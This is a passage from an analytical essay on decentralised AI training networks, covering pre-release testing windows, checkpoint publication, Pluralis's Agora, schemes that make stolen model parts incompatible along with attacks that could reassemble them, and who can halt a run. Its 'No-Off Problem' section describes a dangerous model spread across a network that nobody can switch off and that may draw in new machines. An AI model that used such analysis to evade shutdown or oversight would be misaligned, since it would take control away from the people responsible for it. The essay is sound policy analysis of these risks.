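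The operator could pause training until the test results are in. The results would then apply to the newest version, and no stronger one would appear in the meantime. But three such pauses would add 42 days to a run of about 91, and participants with at least eight data-centre processors each would have to leave them idle or use them for something else during those days. A pause can prevent the next version from being trained, but it would not let the operator withhold the current one, because participants would have it throughout the test.

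### Continuous publication as a gradual release

One reply is that 952 newer versions hardly matter if they are all only slightly better than the one the testers examined. On this view, continuous publication is itself a staged release. Early checkpoints are weaker than the final model, so the public gets access to its abilities gradually, and outsiders can begin testing long before training ends.

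Public checkpoints do help testers. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them as an attacker would, without depending on a company's hosting arrangements. Such arrangements restricted the government institutes' work on Kimi K3. Covenant-72B's first public checkpoint came out well before the run ended, so laboratories had time to study the model, and OpenAI's researchers had found a near-final checkpoint good enough for their purposes.

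The argument depends on ability growing smoothly, so that a test of one checkpoint predicts the ability of the next few hundred. Lidin and colleagues provide a small check on this by comparing the base model immediately before and after its last 90 rounds, when the network switched to higher-quality data.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.4 |
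| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 81.2 | 80.9 | −0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.2 | 81.6 | −0.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.4 | 44.0 | −0.4 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a text) | 81.4 | 80.6 | −0.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 75.7 | 75.9 | +0.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 62.5 | 67.1 | +4.6 |

At the usual pace, 90 rounds take about 32 hours. A 14-day test that began on the last checkpoint before the switch would have ended more than twelve days after training ended. This would have made no difference for six of the seven abilities, but the MMLU result would have been out of date. The MMLU score had risen from 47.5% at 420 billion tokens to 62.5% at about 1.09 trillion, and if the team measured it the same way each time, it rose about 14 times as fast per token in the final phase.

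A jump of 4.6 points on a knowledge exam is not dangerous in itself. Testers who knew what new data the team had chosen could have expected some improvement, though they could not have known how much. Choosing data this way would also work for other subjects. If the final data had concentrated on finding software flaws, any sudden gain would probably have been in hacking, and testing an earlier checkpoint would have given little warning of it.

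A model can also seem to have stopped improving when it has not. Lidin and colleagues saw several measurements level off fairly late in the run, but progress resumed after they reduced the size of the shared correction from 1 to 0.65. Abilities improve at different rates, so a single benchmark can suggest that a model has learned almost nothing when it has made progress elsewhere. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU but scored 76.1% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%.

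All this evidence is weak because none of these tests was designed to detect dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues did track such abilities during fine-tuning, and biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the refusals disappeared and partly because the model improved. But they took these measurements during post-training, so the results cannot show how smoothly the same abilities emerge in a base model.

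They also describe a problem with open-weight releases that applies especially to these networks. A developer who compares each new model only with what is already public may find every step harmless, even though the steps together lead to a dangerous level of risk. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk. A network that produces a version every 21 minutes changes so little each time that comparing a checkpoint with the previous one would almost never give its operator a reason to stop.

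### Keeping post-training private

The Covenant team did its post-training in private, so the chat version still had a pre-release window. Such a window offers less protection the easier it is for someone else to repeat the private stage.

One participant working alone could post-train Covenant-72B without much difficulty. At the speed of the main run, the participant would process the 14.8 billion tokens of the team's post-training in about 17 days. The participant would also need suitable data and some expertise, but Lidin and colleagues took part of their data from open collections of conversations and instructions.

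The private stage made the model easier to use. Covenant-72B-Chat scored 64.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 40.7% for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 26.3%, compared with 10.7%. Covenant's chat model scored 67.4% on MMLU, almost the same as its base model, although the two tests differed slightly in method, so the public base model already had whatever knowledge an attacker might have wanted.

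The balance was very different for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained version of Kimi K3. K3's weights were already public, so Moonshot AI's twelve-day window covered only what the new training had added. That training raised the share of tasks solved on the company's exploit test from 33.3% to 81%. Moonshot says it used substantially more computing power for this post-training than for K3's. An outsider with K3's weights would have needed comparable resources to catch up, and withholding the new weights would have had a real effect until then.

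This approach does not help a network that also distributes post-training. INTELLECT-2's contributors, for example, received each new version of the model during post-training.

### How far the networks' models trail the best

Covenant-72B is roughly as capable as a 2023 model, so losing the chance to test it, stage access to it or withhold it before release matters little if stronger models are already free to download.

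Epoch AI compared training runs by the total number of calculations they used. The largest internet-based runs it counted, among them INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³, about a thousandth of what it estimates for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was still in training, but its total can be worked out with a standard rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

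C is the number of calculations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10²², which matches Epoch AI's figure. For Covenant-72B it gives about 4.8 × 10²³, so that run was within the range Epoch AI had already counted and did not narrow the gap.

The gap may not last. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against roughly fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends continued, the ratio between them would shrink by a factor of four each year:

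$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(20/5)} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, or the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doubted that the trend could continue that long, because the networks would need enormous amounts of hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was the largest of its kind. At its peak, 100 days of its computing power would have amounted to about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, similar to the training of GPT-4. The machines behind Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, which Epoch AI considered enough for a frontier model. It concluded from these cases that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. It did not expect them to catch up this decade.

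The runs of 2026 suggest that growth has slowed, unless a much larger run has escaped notice. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, the largest run would have reached roughly 10²⁵ calculations by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, and by the same rule of thumb Pluralis-8B used about 2.6 × 10²².

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability, because training on many separate machines wastes some of it. Epoch AI extrapolates from small experiments that training on 10,000 machines might take six times as many calculations to get the same result. It also estimates that INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, was about as capable as a conventionally trained model with 1.5 billion.

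The best open-weight models are far closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) records when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model had 368 points. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual delay at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer delay of six to seven months for hacking, and ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

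Someone looking for a model to misuse therefore has little reason to choose Covenant-72B, and its continuous publication probably added almost nothing to what such a person could do. The loss of the window would matter only if a network produced a model that rivaled the best open-weight models in some dangerous ability, though it wouldn't need to match the best closed ones.

A decentralised network might not need to close the thousandfold gap in computing power either, because that gap concerns training from scratch. A network that does only post-training can start from the strongest public model, as INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, and the improvement from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training can add. Size is an obstacle for now. K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, or about 6,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, and would take more than a day to download at 500 megabits per second.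 INTELLECT-2's contributors received each new version of their much smaller model in 14 minutes. Post-training a strong model of moderate size in this way could produce a model worth testing well before decentralised pre-training catches up.

### The case against central control of release

Builders of these networks complain that only a few companies can make large models, which they consider a bigger problem than delayed releases. *GPT@home*, an essay by the decentralised training company Gensyn, argues that the cost now excludes all but the biggest players. It says that if people shared the cost, researchers could publish openly again because they would no longer have to earn back their computing bills. Lidin and colleagues hope that open participation will become the normal way to develop large models.

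Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, makes a related case for open models in general. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. In Mozilla's view, none of them could have met their needs with a hosted model. People who depend on a hosted model are also subject to its owner's prices and rules, and the control that lets an owner withdraw a dangerous model also lets it withdraw one that people find useful.

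Central control also helps only if the owner uses it well. Moonshot released K3's weights even though testers from two governments had found that its safeguards did not prevent attempts at hacking. Contributors who have paid for hardware and electricity can reasonably ask why a company's judgement should count for more than theirs, especially when their model is no better than one Meta gave away in 2023.

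These are good arguments for letting more people train and own models, but weaker ones for handing out every version before anyone has tested it. Mozilla also praises a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released the weights, data and code. The Māori broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, so a group that wants independence from large companies may still want a say in what it gives away. In principle, a cooperative of contributors could own a model, have it tested for two weeks and then publish it. A permissionless data-parallel network cannot hold a model back for testing because its members have to receive the model to train it.

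## Networks in which no participant holds the whole model

A network can avoid handing the whole model to strangers by giving each of them only a part, as Pluralis Research's Agora system did with Pluralis-8B. Strangers can join such a run without closing the pre-release window, unless someone manages to collect all the parts.

### One batch's path through Agora

Pluralis-8B is mostly a stack of 32 similar layers, called transformer blocks, divided among seven stages. The first stage, or head, has six blocks and the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The five body stages have four blocks each. The last stage, or tail, has six blocks and the layer that predicts the next token. Avraham and colleagues call the machines that hold the weights "workers", and each worker has a copy of one stage. For most of the run, the head had 8 workers, the tail had 16 and each body stage had about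 15.

Machines called trainers carry data between the workers. They hold no weights and need no graphics card. A trainer sends a passage of 4,096 tokens to the head worker with the least work relative to its speed. The trainer then passes the activations, the intermediate numbers that each stage returns, to the next stage until a tail worker has calculated the error.

On the return trip, each worker repeats its earlier calculation, which it did not store, and works out how its own weights should change to reduce the error. It keeps the result and sends back only the error signal that the preceding stage needs. The return trip has to use the same workers because copies of a stage differ slightly between averaging rounds. In a test on a model of about 1 billion parameters, choosing workers again for the return trip left the training loss, a measure of prediction error, about 0.4 higher after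 8,000 steps.

Once the workers on a stage have together processed 2,048 passages, each updates its own copy of the stage. Only Pluralis's machines average the workers' weights, and they do so only within a stage. A contributor therefore never receives another stage's weights in the course of its work.

Activations would normally be too large for a home connection. A passage of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token, comes to about 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The model's design confines the part of the signal that the receiver doesn't already have to about 51 dimensions, so machines can send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the receiver reconstructs the full signal exactly. Pluralis says that in the later Pluralis-13B run, workers sent activations directly to one another instead of through trainers.

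### How a newcomer joins

The Authorizer, Pluralis's admission program, assigns each newcomer to whichever body stage needs more machines, so a newcomer can't choose its stage. While it waits in the queue, the newcomer downloads the latest saved copy of that stage from cloud storage, so it can have the weights of one stage before it has done any work.

Pluralis saved these copies every 500 steps, or about every eight hours at the run's average pace, so a newcomer usually starts with old weights. For its first 400 steps, the newcomer receives the other workers' averages without contributing to them. The workers average 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so this is just long enough to refresh every weight once. For another 100 steps, the newcomer processes real data so that its optimizer, the program that turns errors into weight changes, can build up the running statistics it needs. Its weights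 count in the averages only after that.

### The Pluralis-8B run

For the first 5,000 of the run's 60,000 steps, Pluralis used only its own machines. It then admitted contributors, and 330 contributor machines belonging to 176 operators took part over the 40 days. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures, including repeat visits by the same machine. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once and the training loss rose briefly, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

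The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion calculations its processors could theoretically have done. That is 63% of the efficiency of a centralised cluster of Nvidia H100 processors training a model of similar size. The final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues also did a reference run on a dedicated cluster, which they stopped after 27,000 steps. Its loss was slightly lower than the network's at the same points in training.

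Strangers supplied a large share of the computing power, but probably less than half. The head and tail, which ran only on Pluralis's machines, had 30% of the total capacity when the run was at its fastest. Pluralis also kept four machines on each body stage. If these were as powerful as its head and tail machines, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the capacity and strangers 44%. Early in the run, its public dashboard showed Pluralis's share at 92%.

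### Who could assemble Pluralis-8B

Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This fits their description of the contributors, but not of Pluralis. The company had machines on all seven stages at once, and those machines saved the checkpoints, so it only had to load seven of its own files into one program to get a working model.

Contributors were in a much weaker position. They could join only the body stages, so even if they had pooled everything they held, they would have had 20 of the 32 blocks and neither end of the model, and would have had to train replacements for the rest. This protection may not last. The compression method also halves the size of the head, which Avraham and colleagues note could let contributors join the head stage in future.

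It is unclear whether Pluralis ever released the finished model, since neither the paper on the run nor the company's list of past runs links to any weights. Either way, Pluralis had a pre-release window, as an ordinary company does. Hundreds of strangers' machines helped with the training, but only Pluralis, not the contributors, held the complete model, so it could have tested the model for months or kept it private.

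### Making parts from different times incompatible

A contributor could still try to collect the stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names. Of the 208 clients admitted to the Pluralis-8B run, 106 were later readmitted, probably for innocent reasons such as a lost connection. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which the network keeps changing the weights so that the whole model behaves as before, but parts copied at different times don't fit together.

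Suppose, for example, that one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 2, so that together they multiply by 12. The network picks a random number, say 5, then multiplies the first stage's weight by it and divides the second's by it. The weights are now 30 and 0.4, and their product is still 12. But someone who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it has 6 and 0.4, whose product is 2.4.

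In a real model, the weights form matrices, and the random number becomes a random matrix T that has an inverse:

$$V_i\,U_{i+1} = (V_i T)(T^{-1}U_{i+1})$$

V is the last weight matrix of stage i and U is the first of stage i + 1. One stage generates T, sends it with its inverse to its neighbour, and both multiply their share into their weights and delete it. The network repeats this with a new T every 30 seconds, for example. A thief who has stage i from time t and stage i + 1 from a later time t′ needs the product of all the matrices in between:

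$$\hat{T} = T(t+1)\,T(t+2)\cdots T(t')$$

The thief saw only the last of these. If the two times are one step apart, the last is the only one, so Long and colleagues make newcomers wait two steps before they get a stage.

Transformers have a feature that strengthens this defence. Each block adds its input to its output, and this shortcut ties a stage's weights to the random matrices on both of its sides. A thief must then collect every stage within three consecutive steps. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of managing this at some point during n steps as

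$$P \approx (n-2)(3pR)^{S}$$

where p is the share of all machines that the thief controls, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. The result depends heavily on p. Take ten stages with ten copies each, and a million steps, which at 30 seconds a step is nearly a year. A thief with 0.1% of the machines has about one chance in two billion. With 1% of the machines, the exact version of the formula gives a 76% chance. Both figures assume that machines change places at random at every step. Long and colleagues recommend keeping each machine on its stage, which would make the attack far harder.

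### Cost and measured results

Changing the matrices adds little overhead. Long and colleagues estimate that changing them every 30 seconds while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answers queries makes responses take about 3% longer, increases traffic by 0.1% and requires 10% more memory on the graphics cards. In training, changing them every 100 steps makes the run take 1.6% longer and requires less than 1% more memory.

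In tests on two small models, 10,000 changes left the quality of predictions almost the same at 32-bit precision. At 16 bits, rounding errors accumulated until the models were unusable, but keeping a more precise copy on disk solved the problem. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, trained to within 0.01 of their normal loss when T was a random rotation or reflection, which does not stretch the numbers. Matrices that stretched them by more than about 1% made training worse.

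The method does not work with every optimizer. AdamW, which Pluralis-8B used, stores an average of squared corrections. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, so there is no way to convert the stored values when the weights change. Pluralis-8B therefore cannot have had this protection in its published form. Long and colleagues used a different optimizer, Muon, and ran all their tests on single machines instead of a real network.

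### Attacks on the scheme

A thief with a full set of mismatched parts could try to repair them by further training. Long and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with every boundary between layers mismatched. Before this training, the assembled model did about as badly as one with random weights. Reaching a modest level of quality took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch, and a higher level took about 80%, so the stolen parts saved less computing when the model had to be better.

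The strength of this protection depends on how expensive training is. Long and colleagues think an individual thief couldn't afford even a tenth of the training cost of a very large model. A mid-sized company could easily afford 60% of the cost of training a model like Pluralis-8B, though it could also train its own, since the code and data are public.

Another attack uses the activations. If the same text passes through the network at two different times, the activations at a boundary differ only by the missing product of matrices:

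$$X_i(t') = X_i(t)\,\hat{T}$$

Someone who recorded both sides could solve for the missing product and fit the two parts together at almost no cost. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because data reach machines at random and the same text is unlikely to come up twice. This assumption is safer for training than for a public service, where the thief could also be a customer and send the same prompts on different days. A thief could also create a match by feeding in false activations. Long and colleagues expect the network to detect these by comparing them with other copies' output, but report no test of this check. Agora has no defence yet against participants who join to disrupt training, according to Pluralis' *Overview* of the system.

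The scheme doesn't protect against a party that holds every stage at once, because parts from the same moment fit together. Pluralis held every stage throughout its 2026 run. It also doesn't stop a customer from training an imitation on a model's answers. Long and colleagues don't cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing, and they warn that security weakens if many participants are dishonest.

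### Deciding who may use a model that nobody can copy

This design has a commercial purpose. Pluralis' *A Third Path* argues that today's open models exist only because rich companies give away their weights. A network of contributors cannot afford to do that, since anyone with the weights could sell access without paying for the training. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Pluralis founder Alexander Long proposes an alternative called "Protocol Learning", in which contributors receive part-ownership of the model in return for their computing. They get credentials in proportion to their work, and nobody can use the model without a credential. The model stays spread across the contributors' machines, which answer queries together.

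Under Long's strict definition, extracting a usable copy of such a model must take more computing than training one from scratch. The later experiments fall short of this, because repairing the model took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train from scratch, but they come close enough to change what a release decision is about. If nobody can publish the weights, the network has to decide who may use the model, for what purposes and from when. It could give testers access first, wait for their findings, and then open the service to the public or keep it closed. It could also reverse the decision later, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

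Credentials can undermine staged access. If they work from the moment contributors earn them, hundreds of people could be using the model before any tester has seen it. Long also wants credentials to be transferable so that contributors can sell access, but a buyer may be someone the network would never have admitted. To stage access, a network would need a rule that keeps credentials inactive until testing ends and a way to cancel them. Long leaves the credentials' technical details to later work.

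Long and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme prevents people from inspecting the weights or disabling the model, and say that this rules out safety evaluations. That seems too pessimistic for tests that need only the model's answers, like those the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3. The scheme does rule out research on the model's inner workings, and it rules out a worst-case study like OpenAI's on gpt-oss unless the network agrees to fine-tune the model for the testers. But outsiders couldn't fine-tune the model either, so tests of its ordinary behaviour would be a better guide to how people could misuse it. Long counts this as a safety advantage, because anyone who wanted to strip out the safeguards would first have to persuade many other participants.

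### The No-Off Problem

Long considers what he calls the No-Off Problem the most serious risk of Protocol Learning. A few people at a company can order its servers switched off, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. He worries most about a very capable model that turns out to be dangerous and can influence people, whether or not it has goals of its own. Such a model might attract new machines as fast as others leave.

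Paying participants could fund a frontier model, but it would also make the model even harder to shut down. Participants earn more the more useful the model is, so those who switch off lose income, and newcomers have a reason to replace them. Long also expects payment to make these networks large. He estimates that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what the 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw.

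Long writes that everyone would have to withdraw within a short time to stop the model. Strictly, it is enough for every copy of a single stage to disappear. If each machine leaves independently with probability q, the chance that the model keeps running is

$$P(\text{keeps running}) = (1-q^{R})^{S}$$

With seven stages and 15 copies of each, roughly the numbers in Pluralis-8B, the model would have a 99.98% chance of surviving if half the machines left and about a 20% chance if 90% left. The chance would be higher if the remaining machines could load a saved copy of a missing stage. Shutting the model down by persuading participants to leave would therefore require nearly all of them to go.

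Long suggests two ways for outsiders to stop a network if its participants will not. Outsiders could repeatedly join the training and send in bad corrections until they ruin the model. This would be expensive if the network requires a deposit from each participant and destroys it when spot checks reveal bad work, but a government might pay in an emergency. If the network could check all work cheaply and almost perfectly, the attack would fail, and physically disrupting communications might be the only option.

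Sabotage works only while a model is in training, a limit that Long does not discuss. A finished model that only answers queries no longer accepts corrections. Anyone could also use sabotage to wreck a harmless model, so developers have a strong reason to prevent it, and Pluralis plans to do so in Agora. The company also wants training to continue, more slowly, if a government cancels contracts for cloud processors at short notice. That would protect a dangerous project from justified interference as much as it would protect a public project from arbitrary interference.

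Long and colleagues propose a milder remedy, in which a varied group of participants monitors the model, enforces rules on its use and publishes test results continuously. This could catch problems early, but it relies on people to act against a source of their own income.

Long nevertheless concludes that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. With public training data and methods, outsiders could look for hidden faults. Countries that cannot afford their own models could own a share of one. Companies would also have less reason to race each other, because a network could pool more computing power than any of them. The last point is the weakest, since the networks still have far less computing power than the companies.

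### Comparing the two risks

Long compares his networks mainly with a company's servers. The No-Off Problem looks less unusual if the comparison is with the data-parallel networks, which give away their weights during training, because nobody can switch off a published model either.

| | Weights that anyone can download | A model that exists only inside a network |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone with a valid credential |
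| Who can remove its safeguards | Each person with a copy | Participants acting together |
| Who can examine it fully | Any laboratory with suitable hardware | Nobody without the network's help |
| What would stop it | Deleting every copy | Removing every copy of at least one stage, including saved ones |

Published weights pose a greater risk of misuse by individuals than a model split across a network, because the network can refuse someone access and correct a fault for all users at once.

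For a model that is dangerous in itself, the comparison between such a network and downloadable weights is closer. Shutting down a network takes fewer steps than finding every downloaded copy, and its participants are easier to find because they have to stay connected to one another. But a network could run a model too large for any one participant, and its members would share a financial interest in keeping it going, whereas most people who hold downloaded weights earn nothing from them. Outside researchers would also find it harder to discover the danger in time, because they could not examine the model's weights.

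The evidence on the two sides is very unequal. Developers often publish weights, and people do remove the safeguards from them, but no network has yet run a model that nobody could copy or switch off. In Pluralis-8B, the company that ran the first and last stages could have copied the model or switched it off, which is why it could still decide whether to release it.

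## Who can stop a training run

An operator who becomes worried about a model can still stop the training after the network has distributed the current weights to strangers. This prevents the run from producing a stronger version, but everyone who has a copy of the current weights keeps it.

Each of the best-documented runs on permissionless networks depended on a few accounts, programs and services, and the operator controlled many of them. The companies behind these networks still tend to describe them as hard for anyone to stop. Nous Research calls Psyche "censorship-resistant", and Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the machines in Agora.

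| Point of control | Consilience (Psyche) | Covenant-72B (Bittensor) | Pluralis-8B (Agora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the run | Nous Research | Covenant AI, the company behind Templar | Pluralis |
| Changing the blockchain's code | Nous's published description names nobody | Three people who sign network upgrades | No contract; the machines keep shared records |
| Admitting participants | Nous, which approved them | Nobody, if the hardware was sufficient | Pluralis, through the Authorizer |
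| Deciding whose work counts | Participants who check one another | A validator | Pluralis's machines, which did all the averaging |
| Storing checkpoints and updates | Hugging Face and participants | Participants' accounts at Cloudflare, and the largest validator | Pluralis's cloud storage |
| Contributors who leave | Can halt the run | Can slow it | Can slow it |

### The run's creator and the contract key

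The organisation that sets up a run chooses the model's design, the data and the amount of training. It can usually end the run by switching off its own machines and telling the other participants that the project is over, which requires no special technical power. The code for Psyche and Agora is public, so participants who disagreed could in principle start their own run.

Psyche's coordinator contract moves a training run from phase to phase. Anyone able to rewrite the contract would therefore have another way to stop training, by keeping the run in its waiting phase indefinitely. Solana lets developers keep the key for replacing a contract's code or give it up permanently. Nous Research doesn't say in its description of Psyche's architecture whether it kept the key, or which accounts can pause a run. If Nous did keep it, Nous may be able to censor a run even if Psyche resists censorship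 by outsiders.

Freezing the contract would leave the participants' copies and the public checkpoints intact. Participants could resume training from the last checkpoint under a new contract, but they would first have to agree on which contract to use.

Three people jointly manage Bittensor's account for network upgrades, which is a multisig, meaning it needs more than one person's signature. An upgrade can change the rules for every project on the network. For Covenant-72B, the blockchain handled participants' payments and recorded where they stored their updates, while the weights were on their own machines. A hostile upgrade could have stopped the payments and made participants harder to find, but it could not have erased the model.

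Agora keeps its records in distributed hash tables, directories that the participating machines maintain among themselves. Each stage of the model has its own table, and the trainers, the machines that carry data between stages, have another. Pluralis chose this design because it eventually wants a network that works without a central organiser, but in the 2026 run it controlled the training by other means.

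### Agora's Authorizer and the averaging machines

The Authorizer, Pluralis's admission program, also limits how quickly newcomers join. Turning it off would not disconnect machines already in the run, but any that dropped out could not return.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how long the contributors would last. The run's 607 departures come to about 15 a day, from a group of around 60. If each machine kept leaving at the same rate and nobody could join, half would be gone after

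$$t_{1/2} = \frac{60 \times \ln 2}{15} \approx 2.8 \text{ days}$$

Closing admission would remove outside participants only gradually. Pluralis's own machines would remain and could continue training more slowly, so the run wouldn't stop unless Pluralis also wanted it to.

Pluralis could have stopped training at once by switching off either the first or the last stage of the model. Only its machines held those stages, and every batch of text had to pass through both.

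Pluralis also did all the averaging that keeps copies of a stage alike, because part of the calculation would have been lost if a contributor had left mid-round.

Each contributor's software shuts itself down after failing two of its last three averaging rounds. Rounds came about every 19 minutes, so if Pluralis had kept both end stages running but stopped the averaging, contributors' software would probably have shut down within about 40 minutes. Pluralis uses this rule because it has no access to contributors' computers and can't force a faulty one out. The software also shuts down if it loses its connection to other machines or can't find out how far the run has progressed.

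After any of these stops, Pluralis could restart from its saved copies whenever it liked.

### Validators, data servers and storage

In each round, Covenant-72B's validator told the network which updates it had selected, according to the developers, quoted in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026). Without that broadcast, participants could still train their copies for 30 steps and upload the results, but they would have no agreed list of updates to apply. If they each made their own list, their copies would diverge and they would no longer be training one model.

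A validator can also shut out one participant while the run continues. The published rules select updates by how much they improve the model, but the validator's operator could in principle change the program to reject someone's work for another reason. The rejected participant would lose influence and pay, but could still download the updates and keep its copy of the model current. Another validator with the weights and the scoring software could take over if the participants accepted its selections.

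Psyche relies partly on participants to identify computers that should be removed from a run. When a computer doesn't receive another's results, it reports the problem to the coordinator. After enough reports, the coordinator removes the unresponsive computer and gives its data to others. The rule is meant for crashes, but a group could presumably use false reports to remove a working computer. Nous calls practical verification of training results an open problem. A test that is too strict rejects honest participants, while one that is too lenient lets attackers influence the model gradually. An operator that can't yet solve this problem has a good reason to keep requiring approval to join, which lets it refuse participants.

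Someone also has to supply the training text. Psyche lets each participant store a copy or fetch the text from a server. The server's owner could halt a run by turning the server off, unless all participants had local copies. Consilience used FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and The Stack V2, which are all public, so participants who lost a server could have found the data elsewhere.

Cloudflare could have interrupted the training of Covenant-72B by closing the participants' storage accounts. The participants would have lost the files they used to exchange updates, but they could have opened accounts with another company and posted the new addresses. Closing Agora's cloud storage would keep outsiders from joining but would not hinder Pluralis, whose own machines copy their starting weights directly from one another.

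### Token payments

Bittensor pays contributors in tokens, whose value can fall while the cost of hardware stays the same. A participant who receives t tokens a day at price p and spends c a day makes a profit of

$$\text{profit} = tp-c$$

Suppose a participant receives tokens worth $100 a day and spends $90 a day on hardware. If the token price falls by 15%, the participant goes from earning $10 a day to losing $5. If enough participants leave because of such losses, the run could end even though nobody decided to stop it.

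TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, which summarises a broadcast by the Covenant team, suggests that margins were thin. After the large run, the team said that token prices and the cost of B200 processors had left participants little room to optimise. It planned to redesign the incentives and turn more parts of the system into competitions.

The threat is smaller for someone whose processors would otherwise sit idle, because joining costs them little more than the electricity. Nous designed Psyche with such people in mind and lets them leave on fairly short notice when better-paid work comes along. This makes joining less risky, but it also makes the supply of computing power depend on how much other customers will pay.

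People who leave because the pay is too low keep their copies of the model. They may have a new reason to use it, for example by selling access, because training no longer earns them enough.

### How contributors can halt a run by leaving

Psyche doesn't train with fewer than a minimum number of participants. If N computers are in the run and the minimum is M, the smallest group that can halt it by leaving has

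$$L = N-M+1$$

members. With 24 participants and a minimum of 16, nine have to leave, because the remaining 15 are one too few. The minimums in this table are invented for illustration.

| Minimum, with 24 participants | Departures needed to halt the run | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 71% |
| 16 | 9 | 38% |
| 22 | 3 | 13% |

Whoever sets the minimum number of contributors a training run needs also determines how many must leave to stop it. If the minimum is high, a few people can halt the run by dropping out, whether because they object to its purpose or because they have a power cut.

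The operator's own machines also affect who can stop a run. If Nous supplied 16 of the 24 computers, the run would survive the departure of all eight outsiders, but Nous could halt it by withdrawing nine of its machines. The number of participants is therefore of little use here without knowing how many machines each of them owns.

Such a halt lasts only until replacements arrive. In the first example, one newcomer would bring the number back to 16, and the run could restart. A permissionless network can't keep replacements out, so contributors who wanted a lasting stop would also have to persuade potential newcomers not to join. The contributors' departure would also cause the remaining participants to save another checkpoint, because Psyche has them do so whenever too few are left to continue.

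Psyche also interrupts training when too few witnesses, the participants who confirm that results arrived, send their reports, so a smaller group could do more damage by staying in the run and refusing to report. Suppose the coordinator picks five of the 24 participants at random as witnesses for each step and needs four reports. If three participants refuse to report, at least two of them will be picked in about 10% of steps, leaving too few reports. An epoch planned for 500 steps would then last about ten steps on average before the run had to save its progress and start again. Nous mentions no penalty for witnesses who fail to report, though a network could easily add one.

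Lidin and colleagues describe no minimum number of participants for Covenant-72B, and its averaging formula works with any number of updates. The validator usually had several spare updates, so it could replace those lost when a few participants left, if the spares were good enough. If more participants left, each round would cover less text.

In Pluralis-8B, contributors could slow the run but not halt it, because Pluralis had its own machines on every stage. Tests on a model of about 1 billion parameters indicate that unreliable participants are a bigger problem than missing ones. Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the workers completed the averaging, and recovered fully once the failing machines were gone.

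### Nous Research ends Consilience

Nous Research stopped training Consilience after about 6% of the planned 20 trillion tokens. In its announcement, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous called the run a successful test and said it was moving "from provability to performance". It planned to train several models in parallel on Psyche, run small experiments to find a better mixture of training data, and train a version of its Hermes 4 assistant from Seed-OSS-36B, an existing ByteDance model.

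All the evidence indicates that Nous made this decision itself. The announcement explains the change in terms of the company's mission and mentions no consultation with the people who supplied computers. The *Updates & Announcements* section of the Nous Research forum lists a post from 9 October 2025 called "Psyche - Future Directions", which had no replies. No thread title in the forum's topic list, which runs to January 2026, refers to a vote on ending the run. Contributors might have discussed the decision privately or on another site, but Nous does not claim that they did.

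It is less clear how Nous carried out the decision. It may have sent an instruction to the contract, or it may have stopped supplying machines and asked the other approved participants to do the same, and either would have worked.

The same announcement says Psyche's contracts coordinate runs "with no human intermediary". This can be true of the daily routine, in which a program assigns data and starts the next phase without human approval, but people decide whether to begin Consilience, end it or use the network for Hermes instead.

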